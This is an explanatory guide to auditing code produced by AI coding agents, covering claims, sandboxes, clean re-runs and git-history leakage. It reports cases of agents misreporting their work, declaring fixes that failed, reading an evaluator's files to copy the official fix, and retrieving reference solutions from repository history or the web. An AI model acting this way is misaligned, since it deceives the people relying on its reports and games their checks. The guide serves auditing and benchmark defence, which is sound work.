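# Auditing code and skills produced by AI agents: sandboxes, re-running and change histories

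## What an audit of an agent's work has to establish

An audit of software written by an AI system is an independent check of what the system did and how well the result works. It is needed when a developer hands over a whole task and returns to a set of changed files and a short account of the work, often something like "done, all tests pass". That account may well be accurate, but it comes from the party whose work is in question, and a reader who did not follow the work has little else to go on. An auditor is any person or system other than the producer, meaning the AI system together with whoever runs it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call a result verifiable when evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can confirm it. An audit has to meet this standard.

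### Agents, skills and the records they leave

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and receives the output of each before choosing the next. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands and returns the results. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, memory, validators and permission boundaries among the harness's parts. Zhu and Cai write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), for the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts and the user or institution that delegates the task. The results depend on all four, so an audit record that names only the model leaves out much of what produced them.

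As the agent works, the harness can log every action and output in order. This log, called the trajectory, might contain a test command, the line "3 failed", an edit to a file, the same command again and the line "412 passed". The model writes its closing message to the user separately, and nothing in the system ensures that the message matches the log.

Agents also write and use skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, with a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose; scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. An agent loads the names and descriptions of all its skills at startup, a skill's full instructions once it picks that skill, and the remaining files only as the task requires them. Anthropic developed the format and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part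 of the Linux Foundation, in October 2026. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that by the time of the donation people had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. According to Jones's *Agent Skills*, a steering committee drawn from several companies now guides the format. Skills are awkward to audit because prose instructions have no effect until an agent follows them.

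Code is easier to audit because it usually comes with tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the outcome with an expected one. Programmers call this comparison an assertion. A project's tests make up its test suite, and a program called a test runner executes them and prints a summary. A passing test establishes that the software produced the expected outcome for one input, and a passing suite establishes this for each input it tests.

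Most projects keep their files in Git, which records their versions. A commit is a saved state of all the project's files, with an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. The base commit is the one the agent started from. A diff is a line-by-line list of the differences between two states, so the diff between the base commit and the delivered commit shows everything the agent changed in the recorded files, except intermediate changes it later undid or replaced.

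Two further tools, cryptographic hashes and containers, let strangers confirm that they are working with the same files and software. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone can recompute the hash, changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. Git names each commit by a hash computed from its files, message, date and the name of the previous commit, so the name identifies both the files and the history behind them. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs and runs it apart from the rest of the machine. The package also has a hash, which an auditor can use to fetch exactly the same package.

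### Four questions in one short sentence

In this invented example, a small Python library reads comma-separated text files, but its parser splits one record into two when a quoted field contains a line break. The library's owner asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent edits the parser and reports that it has fixed the bug, that all 412 existing tests pass, that parsing is 15% faster, and that it weakened no test.

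When an agent reports that "all 412 tests pass", an audit has to answer four separate questions, each requiring different evidence: whether the tests ran, whether they passed on exactly the version delivered, whether they test what matters, and whether the agent changed anything to make them pass.

An audit has to establish whether the checks ran, because an agent can report a run that never happened, and a run can start but stop before it reaches the tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a Python framework for websites, whose edit put an undefined name into a function that the test runner itself calls. The runner crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests, but the agent declared the bug fixed. Gao classes such a run as "unknown" rather than as a pass or a failure, which seems right because neither test ran.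 An auditor looks in the trajectory for the command and its full output, then re-runs the command in an environment that the producer does not control. After the re-run, whether the agent really ran the tests matters for how far to trust its other statements, but hardly at all for judging the code.

A passing check applies only to the version of the files it was run on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation between a developer and an agent in which the agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was for an older commit, and the new build had not yet started. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program file that differed from every version it had run. One small edit after the last test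 run is enough to cause this mismatch.

The agent may also misread the outcome. In another conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered the output of a linter, a program that scans code for faults, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and then reported "All clean". The linter prints that line even when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error. The remedy for both kinds of mistake is to identify the version by its hash, re-run the check on that version and keep the whole output.

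Even if the tests really passed on the right version of the code, the result may have little bearing on the claim being audited. In the invented library, all 412 tests passed before the agent started, when the bug was still there. Their passing again afterwards is evidence that the agent broke nothing they cover, but not that it fixed the bug.

Gao gives a real case that is harder to spot. The task was to fix a wrapper around an output stream, whose explicit `flush` command (an instruction to send pending output on at once) never reached the underlying stream. The Qwen model left that command broken and instead added a flush to every `write`. The project's official test writes, flushes, writes again, and then checks that the stream received a flush at some point. The test passed because the writes had triggered flushes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit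 command, the repair failed. It also crashed on output objects that can write but not flush, which the original code had handled. The weak test in this case was the project's own, although the more familiar problem is an agent writing tests that suit its own code. An auditor deals with both problems by adding tests that the agent neither wrote nor saw.

An agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too. It can turn a failure into a pass by deleting an assertion or changing an expected value, and re-running the delivered files will only reproduce that pass. To detect such edits, the auditor has to read the history of file changes since the base commit.

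### How often accounts and records disagree

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared what coding agents did with what they reported, for about two dollars per configuration. Each scenario consists of a small repository and a one-line instruction. Every repository has a proper solution, a shortcut that resembles one, and a check that the agent never sees. Parikh scored the runs by comparing the changes on disk with the agent's messages, using counts and fixed lists of phrases instead of a language model. The fourteen configurations were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and eleven models in a harness called OpenCode. Each ran six scenarios three times, with nobody approving the steps.

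In their 12 runs on work tasks, most configurations never took the shortcut while reporting the job as done; Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The configurations differed far more when the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Over six replies, Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never silently went along, while Codex did so every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash also did so every time in OpenCode, but in only three of six replies in Gemini CLI, so the audit record should include the harness.

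Parikh's third count is the most relevant to an auditor because it compares the agent's final message with its own command log. Gemini CLI had a mismatch in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, and most configurations had none. Five in 18 is not a rate of false claims about tests, because a mismatch could be a report that tests passed when the agent had run none, a destructive command that the agent never mentioned, or a run that edited files and ended with almost no message.

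The samples are small, and each scenario has only one wording. An agent that takes the shortcut one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of never taking it in 12 independent runs. The results suggest what behavior is typical, but they can't rule out shortcuts by any particular agent.

Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate: 162 of 435 reports from real sessions (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's records contradict or that goes further than the records support. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Parikh looked for gross mismatches in short, constructed tasks, while Yang and colleagues read every checkable statement in reports on real projects, where there is more to overstate. They also sorted 339 claims from a separate collection, which agents had conceded were wrong after users challenged them. Only 13 of these (3.8%)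 misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. In 235 (69%), the agent had overstated what the work achieved, often after making real edits and running checks that did pass. An auditor should expect agents to draw too large a conclusion from a real test run more often than they invent one.

Both numbers are subject to selection effects, because the sessions come from developers who agreed to log their work in public and the 339 claims are ones that somebody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This is a share of complaints, not of reports, so it cannot be compared with the 37%. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but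 the overall rate of complaints per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more common in absolute terms.

Getting agents to run their tests does not eliminate over-claims. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 over-claims across its agents. In *AgentSWE*, the record did not support nine of the builders' reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are too small to justify accepting every admission unchecked, but an auditor short of time should start with the reports of success.

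Software can do part of the comparison between an agent's report and its log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads both and flags unsupported claims. It caught 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. Such tools need exact rules for what they count. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) defines when an agent "ran tests", how its last run ended and when its closing messages amount to a claim of success. Even so, the share of cases with both a passing last run and a claim of success was 61.3% under the first implementation of these rules and 56.3% under the second. Even a careful comparison assumes that the log is reliable, and it cannot reveal what the agent's own checks failed to exercise.

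### From a report to claims that can fail

Before checking anything, the auditor has to turn the agent's report into claims. A claim is a statement about an output that a stated procedure could show to be false. "Done" and "the code is cleaner now" are not claims in this sense. A claim has to specify the base commit, the hash of the output, an identifier for the environment, the exact command, the expected result, and how far the actual result can differ from the expected one and still count as agreement.

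In the invented example, all four claims share the same base commit, `7c1e04a`, the same delivered commit, `e93b5d2` (both hashes shortened), and the same environment, a container image whose hash begins `b81f`. The other items differ from claim to claim.

| Claim | Exact command | Expected result | Permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change fixes the bug | `python -m rowparse linebreak.csv` | One record; on the base commit, two | None |
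| All 412 existing tests pass | `pytest tests/`, with the test files of the base commit | 412 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped | None |
| Parsing is 15% faster | `python bench/parse.py --runs 30` on both commits, same machine | Median time at most 0.85 of the base commit's | Up to 0.88 |
| The agent weakened no test | `git diff 7c1e04a e93b5d2 -- tests/ bench/ pytest.ini` | No existing line removed or altered | New test files |

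Writing the claims out exposes gaps in the original message. The bug claim now depends on a particular input file, and on that file giving the wrong answer before the change. Without the second condition, a test that could never fail would count as proof. "Existing" has to mean the tests present at the base commit. If the agent had added one test and the runner still reported "412 passed", one of the old tests would be missing.

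The speed claim is the least precise of the four. "15% faster" could mean that parsing takes 15% less time, as in the table, or that the library parses 15% more data per second, which shortens the time by only 13%. The difference between these readings is two thirds of the permitted deviation. A container also does not determine which processor the code runs on, so the environment identifier for this claim must name the machine as well. For the fourth claim, a diff can show whether any existing lines changed. If any did, the auditor has to judge whether the change weakened a test, so the claim should list each altered line with the agent's reason for altering it.

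Gao records each item of evidence in more detail, as five parts (h, c, p, o, w): the hash of the source, the check selected, the phase the run reached, the operation in question, and the witness, which is the recorded observation that supports the verdict. The phase distinguishes a failed test from a runner that crashed before reaching the test. The flush case depended on the operation and the witness, because the assertion recorded a flush from the wrong operation. For the parsing bug, the operation is reading a quoted field that contains a line break, and the witness should be the list of records the parser returns.

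Yang and colleagues also ask for a statement of what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its startup in isolation, with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent could have reported the isolated test and noted that startup in the real program was still untested, which would have been true and just as informative about the work done. In the invented example, the agent might note that it ran everything on Linux, so files with Windows line endings remain unchecked.

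Narrowing a claim is different from withdrawing it. An agent that hedges every sentence makes no false claims but tells the reader nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluation that rewards only the absence of false claims will favour reports that leave things out. They propose comparing an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged report on the same work, giving all three the same credit for the task but different scores for the reporting.

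Few agents today deliver claims in a form like this, so the auditor usually has to draft them. The auditor should finish the draft, including the deviations, before the first run. An auditor who sets the tolerance for the speed claim after seeing a ratio of 0.91 can choose whether the claim passes.

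## Setting up an isolated environment for the audit

To check most of the claims about the parsing library, the auditor has to run code that an agent wrote, and should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change and contact. A test suite is an ordinary program, so without these limits it can delete the auditor's files or send them elsewhere, whether through malice or a careless clean-up step. A sandbox also makes the result easier to interpret, because if nothing outside the declared inputs can affect a run, a pass has to come from those inputs. On the auditor's own laptop, the tests might pass only because a newer version of some library happens to be installed.

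An audit environment has to protect the auditor and produce interpretable results, and a set-up can do one and fail at the other. A virtual machine with open internet access protects the auditor well, but its results may depend on what a server returned during that run. An ordinary container with fixed dependencies and no network gives interpretable results but protects less well against hostile code.

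### What the audited code shares with the host

The kinds of isolation differ mainly in how much of the auditor's machine (the host) the audited code still uses. The most important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs use it by making requests called system calls.

The lightest option runs the code as an ordinary process while the kernel restricts which files and network connections the code can use. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux tool of this kind that needs no administrator rights. The tool's design goals include starting in under 10 milliseconds and capturing a run's file changes so the user can keep or discard them.

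A container gives the code its own view of the file system, the processes and the network, but it uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the host. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) timed Docker, a widely used container program, at 568 milliseconds per start on a cloud machine with a solid-state disk and 1,157 with a hard disk. Creating the separate views took only 8 to 10 milliseconds of this. Start-up times varied by only 2.5% across images from 5 to 155 megabytes, so using a smaller image saves almost no start-up time. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), runc, the low-level program that launches the container, took about 65 milliseconds.

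A user-space kernel sits between the code and the host's kernel. The best-known one, Google's gVisor, intercepts most system calls and handles them in a separate program, which leaves less of the host's kernel exposed. This makes system calls slower, and according to *Sandlock*, gVisor has trouble with build tools that depend on fine details of the kernel's behavior. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files that the host supplies, so the auditor should provide copies rather than the originals.

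A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own reduced kernel on simulated hardware, so the audited code has no direct contact with the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon uses microVMs for its Lambda and Fargate services, and that commercial agent sandboxes such as E2B use them too. *Tracekit Box* puts the boot time of Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Kata Containers, which wraps each container in a small virtual machine, took 6.7 seconds to start on the Arm system in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), compared with 1.0 second for runc. Restoring a saved snapshot can shorten startup. In *Nanvix* (2026), Firecracker restored from a snapshot started about as fast as Nanvix, an operating system designed for quick starts, while gVisor took 6 to 11 times as long. A snapshot is safe for an audit as long as the auditor took it before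 any audited code ran.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime program executes, and code in this format can use only the functions the runtime gives it. In *Kirin* (2026), the slowest WebAssembly starts took a fifth as long as the slowest Docker starts, and WebAssembly was 1.62 times as energy-efficient. But someone has to compile the code to this format first. Software that launches other programs or relies on native libraries often won't run without changes, and an auditor who makes those changes is no longer testing what the producer delivered.

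| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Kernel, and whatever files the rules allow | Under 10 ms (*Sandlock*'s goal) | Short checks of largely trusted code |
| Container | Kernel | 65 ms for runc alone; 568 ms for Docker on an SSD | Re-runs for a known producer |
| User-space kernel | Host kernel, behind an intermediary | 6 to 11 times Nanvix's | Less trusted code with ordinary needs |
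| Small virtual machine | Hardware and the virtual machine software | Low hundreds of ms (Firecracker); 6.7 s (Kata, one Arm system) | Code from unknown producers |
| WebAssembly | The runtime program and the kernel beneath it | A fifth of Docker's in the worst case | Small, self-contained functions |

These times come from different machines and measure different steps (runc alone takes 65 milliseconds in one study and one second in another), so the options can't be ranked precisely. Start-up time hardly matters for a single audit, because installing dependencies and running the tests usually takes far longer. It matters more if the auditor wants a fresh sandbox for every test. For 412 tests, Docker at Khan's 568 milliseconds would add about four minutes, and Kata at 6.7 seconds would add 46. Otherwise the choice should depend on how far the auditor trusts the producer. An auditor who chooses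 a virtual machine can still use a container image and its hash, since the image can run inside the machine.

### From a fresh checkout to disposal

Most of the evidence on preparing an isolated audit environment comes from coding benchmarks. In the SWE-bench family, an agent gets a bug report and a real repository as it stood before the bug was fixed, and its changes are then checked with hidden tests. The operators of these benchmarks check agents' work thousands of times, and several have published what went wrong.

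The auditor should start with a fresh copy of the files, fetched from the repository by commit hash rather than taken from the agent's reply. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) compared two ways of collecting an agent's changes, using the same model and harness. When the agent wrote out its changes as text, 69.1% of them could not be applied to the repository, and it resolved 19.3% of the tasks. When it edited the files directly and the benchmark's software extracted the diff, it resolved 71.2%.

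The auditor next records the exact versions and hashes of the dependencies, the other software that the code needs, and downloads everything before turning off the network for the run. Even a small mismatch can spoil a result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes two harnesses that gave the agent a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component for its own copy, and the grader then crashed on that component.

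The sandbox should hold no passwords, access tokens or keys, and the code should run as a user without administrator rights. Cloud machines need an extra check, because many offer an internal "metadata" address from which programs can obtain credentials. Every sandbox in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project that trains coding agents, tries three such addresses at startup and aborts the run if any responds.

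The auditor keeps the network off unless a claim depends on it, and then allows named destinations and records each request. The block has to sit outside the sandbox, since code inside can change any proxy settings it finds there. A list of forbidden sites is weaker than a list of permitted ones. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking five GitHub addresses and warns that its fixes may be incomplete, whereas Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only the server that runs its model. Some tests, however, need the network. *Arctic-SWE* found that nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that contact outside servers. All nine timed out offline, whatever the agent had written, although agents had solved each of them with the network on. An auditor who sees such a timeout should mark the result as unknown and repeat the test with recorded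 access.

Limits on time, memory and the number of processes keep a faulty program from running forever or using up the machine's resources, but a badly chosen limit can itself cause failures. In Dan and colleagues' benchmark, a tool that runs tests in parallel started up to 128 workers on small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Capping it at four workers fixed the problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) scores a run zero when a build fails, when fewer tests run than expected or when time runs out. This is sensible for a benchmark because an agent could otherwise gain by keeping tests from running. An auditor reporting on a claim should count such runs as unknown, as Gao does with crashed runners, and look for the cause.

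During the run, a logger outside the audited code has to record which files change, which processes start and which connections the code attempts. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a problem that was found through an outside log. Runs with Claude Code took far longer than their commands required, because the harness sent a request to a second model before every shell command to check whether the command was safe. The set-up had no route to that model, so each request hung for about 120 seconds. The agent's output and the harness's logs did not show this, but the records of the proxy that carried all the model traffic did. What an outside log can contain depends on the type of sandbox. The host can log every process in a container, but for a virtual machine it can log mainly network and disk traffic. Recording process events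 in a virtual machine requires a logger inside it that the audited code has no permission to access.

Before judging the delivered version, the auditor should run a case with a known answer. Dan and colleagues confirm that, for every task, the reference solution passes and an empty change fails. Such controls can reveal faulty tasks. Besides the nine tasks that need a network, *Arctic-SWE* excluded eight more, including two whose reference solution fails the task's own tests and one that passes before any edits. In an audit, the base commit can serve as the control.

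Finally, the auditor copies out the results and logs and deletes the sandbox. The outcome of each step is worth checking, as well as whether the command reported an error. *Arctic-SWE* lets its clean-up of repository history fail without stopping a run. In one training run the clean-up never happened, and nobody noticed for 240 steps, until a direct check of the repository's state revealed it.

### Why the agent's own workspace cannot give the verdict

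Running the tests in a fresh copy keeps leftovers from the agent's run from affecting the results. Besides source code, a run leaves behind caches, installed packages, compiled files and locks, and Dan and colleagues found that these led to both false passes and false failures. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests where the agent left off, which is convenient because everything is already installed there.

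Some correct work failed. Python keeps compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if its record of the source file's size and timestamp still matches. After an agent had set its changes aside and then restored them, an outdated copy could still match, and the tests ran the old code. In 44 other runs, the software could not install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that they replace.

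When agents could not download a library, a few made an imitation of it outside the recorded source files. All of these runs passed in the agent's sandbox but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the changes to a clean container. Testing in a clean container does not reveal an imitation that is part of the delivered change, so they also search each change for dependencies that point to code within the change and for large new directories that resemble a third-party library.

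An agent's tests can clash with the auditor's even in a fresh container. In a task on Fiber, a web framework, Le and colleagues' agent fixed the fault correctly and improved an existing test. The developers' official test changed the same lines, so the evaluation software could not add it and recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run of their benchmark. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the official tests.

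The agent must also have no access to the component that evaluates its work. *Multi-step SWE* treats the agent's code as potentially hostile and runs it under a user account that cannot change the score. Le and colleagues found that the agent must also be prevented from reading the evaluator's files. An early version of their harness gave the agent administrator rights in a container that held those files. In one PHP task, the agent's first six actions all went to the evaluator's directory, and its edits ended up identical to the official fix stored there. The researchers now keep the agent's and evaluator's files in separate storage.

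Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the same separation to the status of a task, so an agent's own report can only mark it as ready for checking. In 1,750 runs that Jarmak cites, one model submitted work every time, yet an external check found only 44% of its tasks solved. Jarmak also records the version of the checker with each verdict. Separate user accounts won't help if the producer runs the testing service or can edit the script that turns test output into "pass", because the audit then depends on the producer's own report again.

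### When the environment contains the answer

A sandbox with no network access can still contain the solution to the task. Checking out an old commit in Git changes the visible files, but later commits stay in the repository. Many benchmark images include a project's full repository, so an agent can find the commit that fixed the bug with an ordinary history command.

A library's owner who only wants a working parser may not mind that the agent found the fix in the change history. The source of the fix matters when the claim is about the agent, for instance that it solves 70% of such tasks, or when an auditor asks a second agent to redo the work as an independent check.

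Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of leaving later commits in the repository on 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The software that built the images had cleaned the Python repositories, but in the others it had only removed the link to the online copy. They ran eight models before and after deleting the later commits, and no model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each figure comes from a single run, so a small fall for any one model could be due to chance. But if the clean-up made no difference, the chance that none of the eight would improve is only about 1 in 256, or slightly higher allowing for ties.

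The effect is uneven in a larger comparison on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) kept the visible files identical and removed only the later history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested models at the coding-tool company Cursor and blocked access to both the history and the open web.

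| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | What the test closed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Gupta and colleagues) | Later history | 57.45 | 50.58 |
| GPT-5.4 (Gupta and colleagues) | Later history | 59.90 | 56.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gupta and colleagues) | Later history | 54.00 | 54.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next (Gupta and colleagues) | Later history | 57.75 | 43.39 |
| Opus 4.8 Max (Jain) | History and web | 87.1 | 73.0 |
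| Composer 2.5 (Jain) | History and web | 74.7 | 54.0 |

Scores for most of the other models that Gupta and colleagues tested changed by about a point or less, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points in their study, which removed only the change history, but less than one point in Jain's, which also removed web access. Prompts may explain part of this difference, because Jain saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. A correction factor measured with one harness therefore can't be applied to another.

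Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to inspect the history before editing. With this instruction, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 64.51%, 21 points above its score with the later history removed. They did not give the same instruction to models working in the cleaned repositories, so some of the difference may come from legitimate use of earlier history. Their separate estimate of the share due to leaked commits is still large, at 27.6% of tasks for this model.

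The number of runs in which an agent saw the reference solution will often overstate the effect on its score, because the agent could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so about a third of those successes depended on the copying. GPT-5.4 displayed the exact fixing commit in successful runs on 5.33% of tasks, but its score fell by only 3.32 points when the commit was removed.

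Training can turn an occasional shortcut into a habit. In one *Arctic-SWE* run without clean-up, the share of attempts that looked past the starting commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, because retrieving the fix earned reward. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe noticing the same problem at the AI company Poolside when a model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Cleaning the history removed only the shallowest of several shortcuts.

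### Deleting history, starting afresh or screening afterwards

To delete the later history, *Arctic-SWE* detaches the working copy from its branch, deletes every branch and tag, removes the links to online copies, empties Git's log of earlier positions, and then deletes every commit that nothing points to. This last step has to follow the others because Git keeps a commit for as long as something refers to it. The project then checks that no branches, tags or links remain. An auditor who knows the hash of the fix can test the result more directly by looking up that commit in Git, which should return an error.

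Deleting later commits keeps the earlier history, which a developer would normally consult, but that history sometimes contains the answer. Le and colleagues describe a fault in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned that an older problem, number 56, had come back. The agent searched the history for that number and found a commit containing exactly the change it needed. Its repair followed the old one almost line for line and passed both the security test and the developers' own test. Le and colleagues don't consider the search improper, since a human developer would have done the same, but the result is weak evidence that the agent could have worked out the repair itself.

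Le and colleagues, Jain, and the Center for AI Safety all discard the whole history and start a new repository with a single commit. This closes both routes and is easy to verify, because the log should contain only one entry. However, the agent loses legitimate context, and some projects work out their version number from old tags and may not build without them. Jain and the Center for AI Safety restore the original history for the final tests. Until then, the Center for AI Safety keeps it in a hidden directory of the same container. Storing it outside the sandbox would be safer, given what Le and colleagues' agent found in the evaluator's directory.

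Screening examines the trajectory after the run instead of changing the environment. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used `git log` or `git show` and its settings could not forbid them. The rule is easy to apply, but it penalizes agents that looked at the history and learned nothing useful from it. It also misses other commands that reveal the same commits, such as comparisons between branches. Jain had a model review each complete trajectory without showing it whether the run had passed. The model classified Opus 4.8 Max as having found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the history in 9%, so blocking only the history would have left the more common source available.

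A single commit and a closed network are the best choice for a new run meant to measure what an agent can do, with screening as a check on both. When the run is already over and the producer has delivered only the files and the log, screening is the only option. No method removes what a model memorized in training, and Dan and colleagues list this among the limits of their protocol.

### The parsing library in its sandbox

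Suppose the auditor of the parsing library has never dealt with its producer. The auditor runs the container image `b81f` inside a small virtual machine, on a Linux computer that is doing nothing else. Outside the sandbox, the auditor clones the repository, confirms the two commit hashes and runs `git diff` to check the claim that the agent weakened no test, since comparing files does not execute the library. The auditor then exports two copies of the files without their history. One is the base commit `7c1e04a`, and the other is the delivered commit `e93b5d2` with `tests/`, `bench/` and `pytest.ini` taken from the base commit.

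Inside the sandbox, the code runs as an ordinary user that can read the source files but write only to a scratch directory. It has no credentials and no network access. A limit of ten minutes and two gigabytes of memory leaves plenty of room for a test suite that takes 40 seconds.

The auditor runs the base commit first. It should turn `linebreak.csv` into two records and pass all 412 tests. If it passes only 409, the environment or the tests are faulty, and the auditor has to resolve that before judging the agent's change. If the three failing tests fetch a sample file from a website, for example, the auditor would allow access to that one address and rerun both commits, logging every request.

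The auditor runs the bug check and the test suite on the delivered commit, each in a new sandbox. To check the speed claim, the auditor alternates between the two commits on the same machine, using a new sandbox for each run. A Mac running Docker Desktop would be a poor choice for this comparison because Khan measured 9.5 times as much variance in processor throttling there as on native Linux, and the permitted deviation between 0.85 and 0.88 is too small to tolerate much noise.

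A short program on the host compares the outputs with the expected results. The test runner loads the library into its own process, so the agent's code was running in the same process that printed "412 passed". The bug check depends less on the runner, because the host program can compare the returned record with the expected one directly. The auditor then saves the full output, the event logs, the image hash and the limits, and deletes the sandboxes. If the owner also wanted a second agent to attempt the fix independently, that agent would have to start from a new repository containing only the files of `7c1e04a`, because a full clone would include `e93b5d2`.

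## Re-running the checks the agent reported

Once the sandbox is ready, the auditor can re-run the checks the agent reported. A re-run shows whether the stated command gives the stated result on the delivered files when someone other than the agent runs it, but not whether the check was worth running.

### From the hash to a verdict

The auditor starts by comparing the full hash of the delivered commit with the hash in the claim, and stops if they differ. If the producer fixes something during the audit, the fixed version needs its own runs. Jarmak recommends that automated pipelines also treat a correction as a new candidate and keep the verdict on the old one.

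Next, the auditor builds the base commit, applies the agent's diff to a second copy, and builds that copy the same way from the same image, so that the two builds differ only by the diff. Both builds should install only the packages declared in the files, because extra libraries in the image can hide a dependency that the agent forgot to list.

Before re-running the checks, the auditor restores the base commit's tests, benchmark scripts and test settings. The auditor runs any tests the agent added separately and lists their results on a separate line. Sometimes an original test fails only because the owner asked for different behavior, such as a new error message, and then a person has to compare the test with the request.

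The auditor then runs the command exactly as written in the claim, keeps the whole output and compares every number with the claim. Checking the exit code, which only indicates success or failure, is not enough. A run that ends with "409 passed, 3 skipped" also returns a success code, but it doesn't match a claim of 412 passes.

The auditor marks the claim as reproduced if the result falls within the permitted deviation, and as not reproduced if it falls outside. If the check gives no result, the auditor records that it could not be run.

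### When a check could not be run

Agents' work often falls into the "could not be run" category, which includes the crashed test runners that Gao classes as "unknown". Vangala and Malik (2026) asked three agents to write 50 small programs in each of four languages, with a complete list of the packages needed, and tried the results in clean containers (*Code That Works, Environments That Don't*). Claude Code had both the highest and the lowest success rates at the first attempt, with 96% of its JavaScript programs running but only 18% of its Java programs. After the agents saw the error messages and had up to ten attempts at repair, at least 94% of the programs ran for every agent in every language, including all of Claude Code's. Treating every program that failed to run at first as wrong would have meant rejecting 82% of Claude Code's Java programs, although some of the repairs may have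 changed the code as well as the package list.

The cause can be more serious. An earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), found that 95 of 300 projects did not run from a clean start. Missing packages explained only about a tenth of the failures, and most came from faults in the code itself, such as broken syntax and wrong file paths. The auditor therefore has to look for the cause of a failure and relate it to the producer's claim. A syntax error that stops the project from running refutes a claim that it starts on a clean machine, but leaves a claim about its speed untested.

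The auditor's own set-up can also be at fault. *REAP* (2026), a method for turning developers' sessions with coding agents into a benchmark, has to allow for temporary infrastructure failures. The paper also describes an earlier benchmark for which 90 human reviewers screened out environments where tests failed regardless of the solution.

An auditor should publish how many claims they reproduced, how many they failed to reproduce and how many they could not run, because a single success rate can mislead. Suppose an auditor checks 20 claims, reproduces 12, fails to reproduce 2 and cannot run 6. Counting the six as failures gives a success rate of 60%, but may penalize the producer for a problem in the auditor's sandbox. Counting them as successes gives 90%, but rewards code that breaks the test runner. Leaving them out gives 86%, but still rewards a producer whose weakest claims happen to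 be the ones nobody can run.

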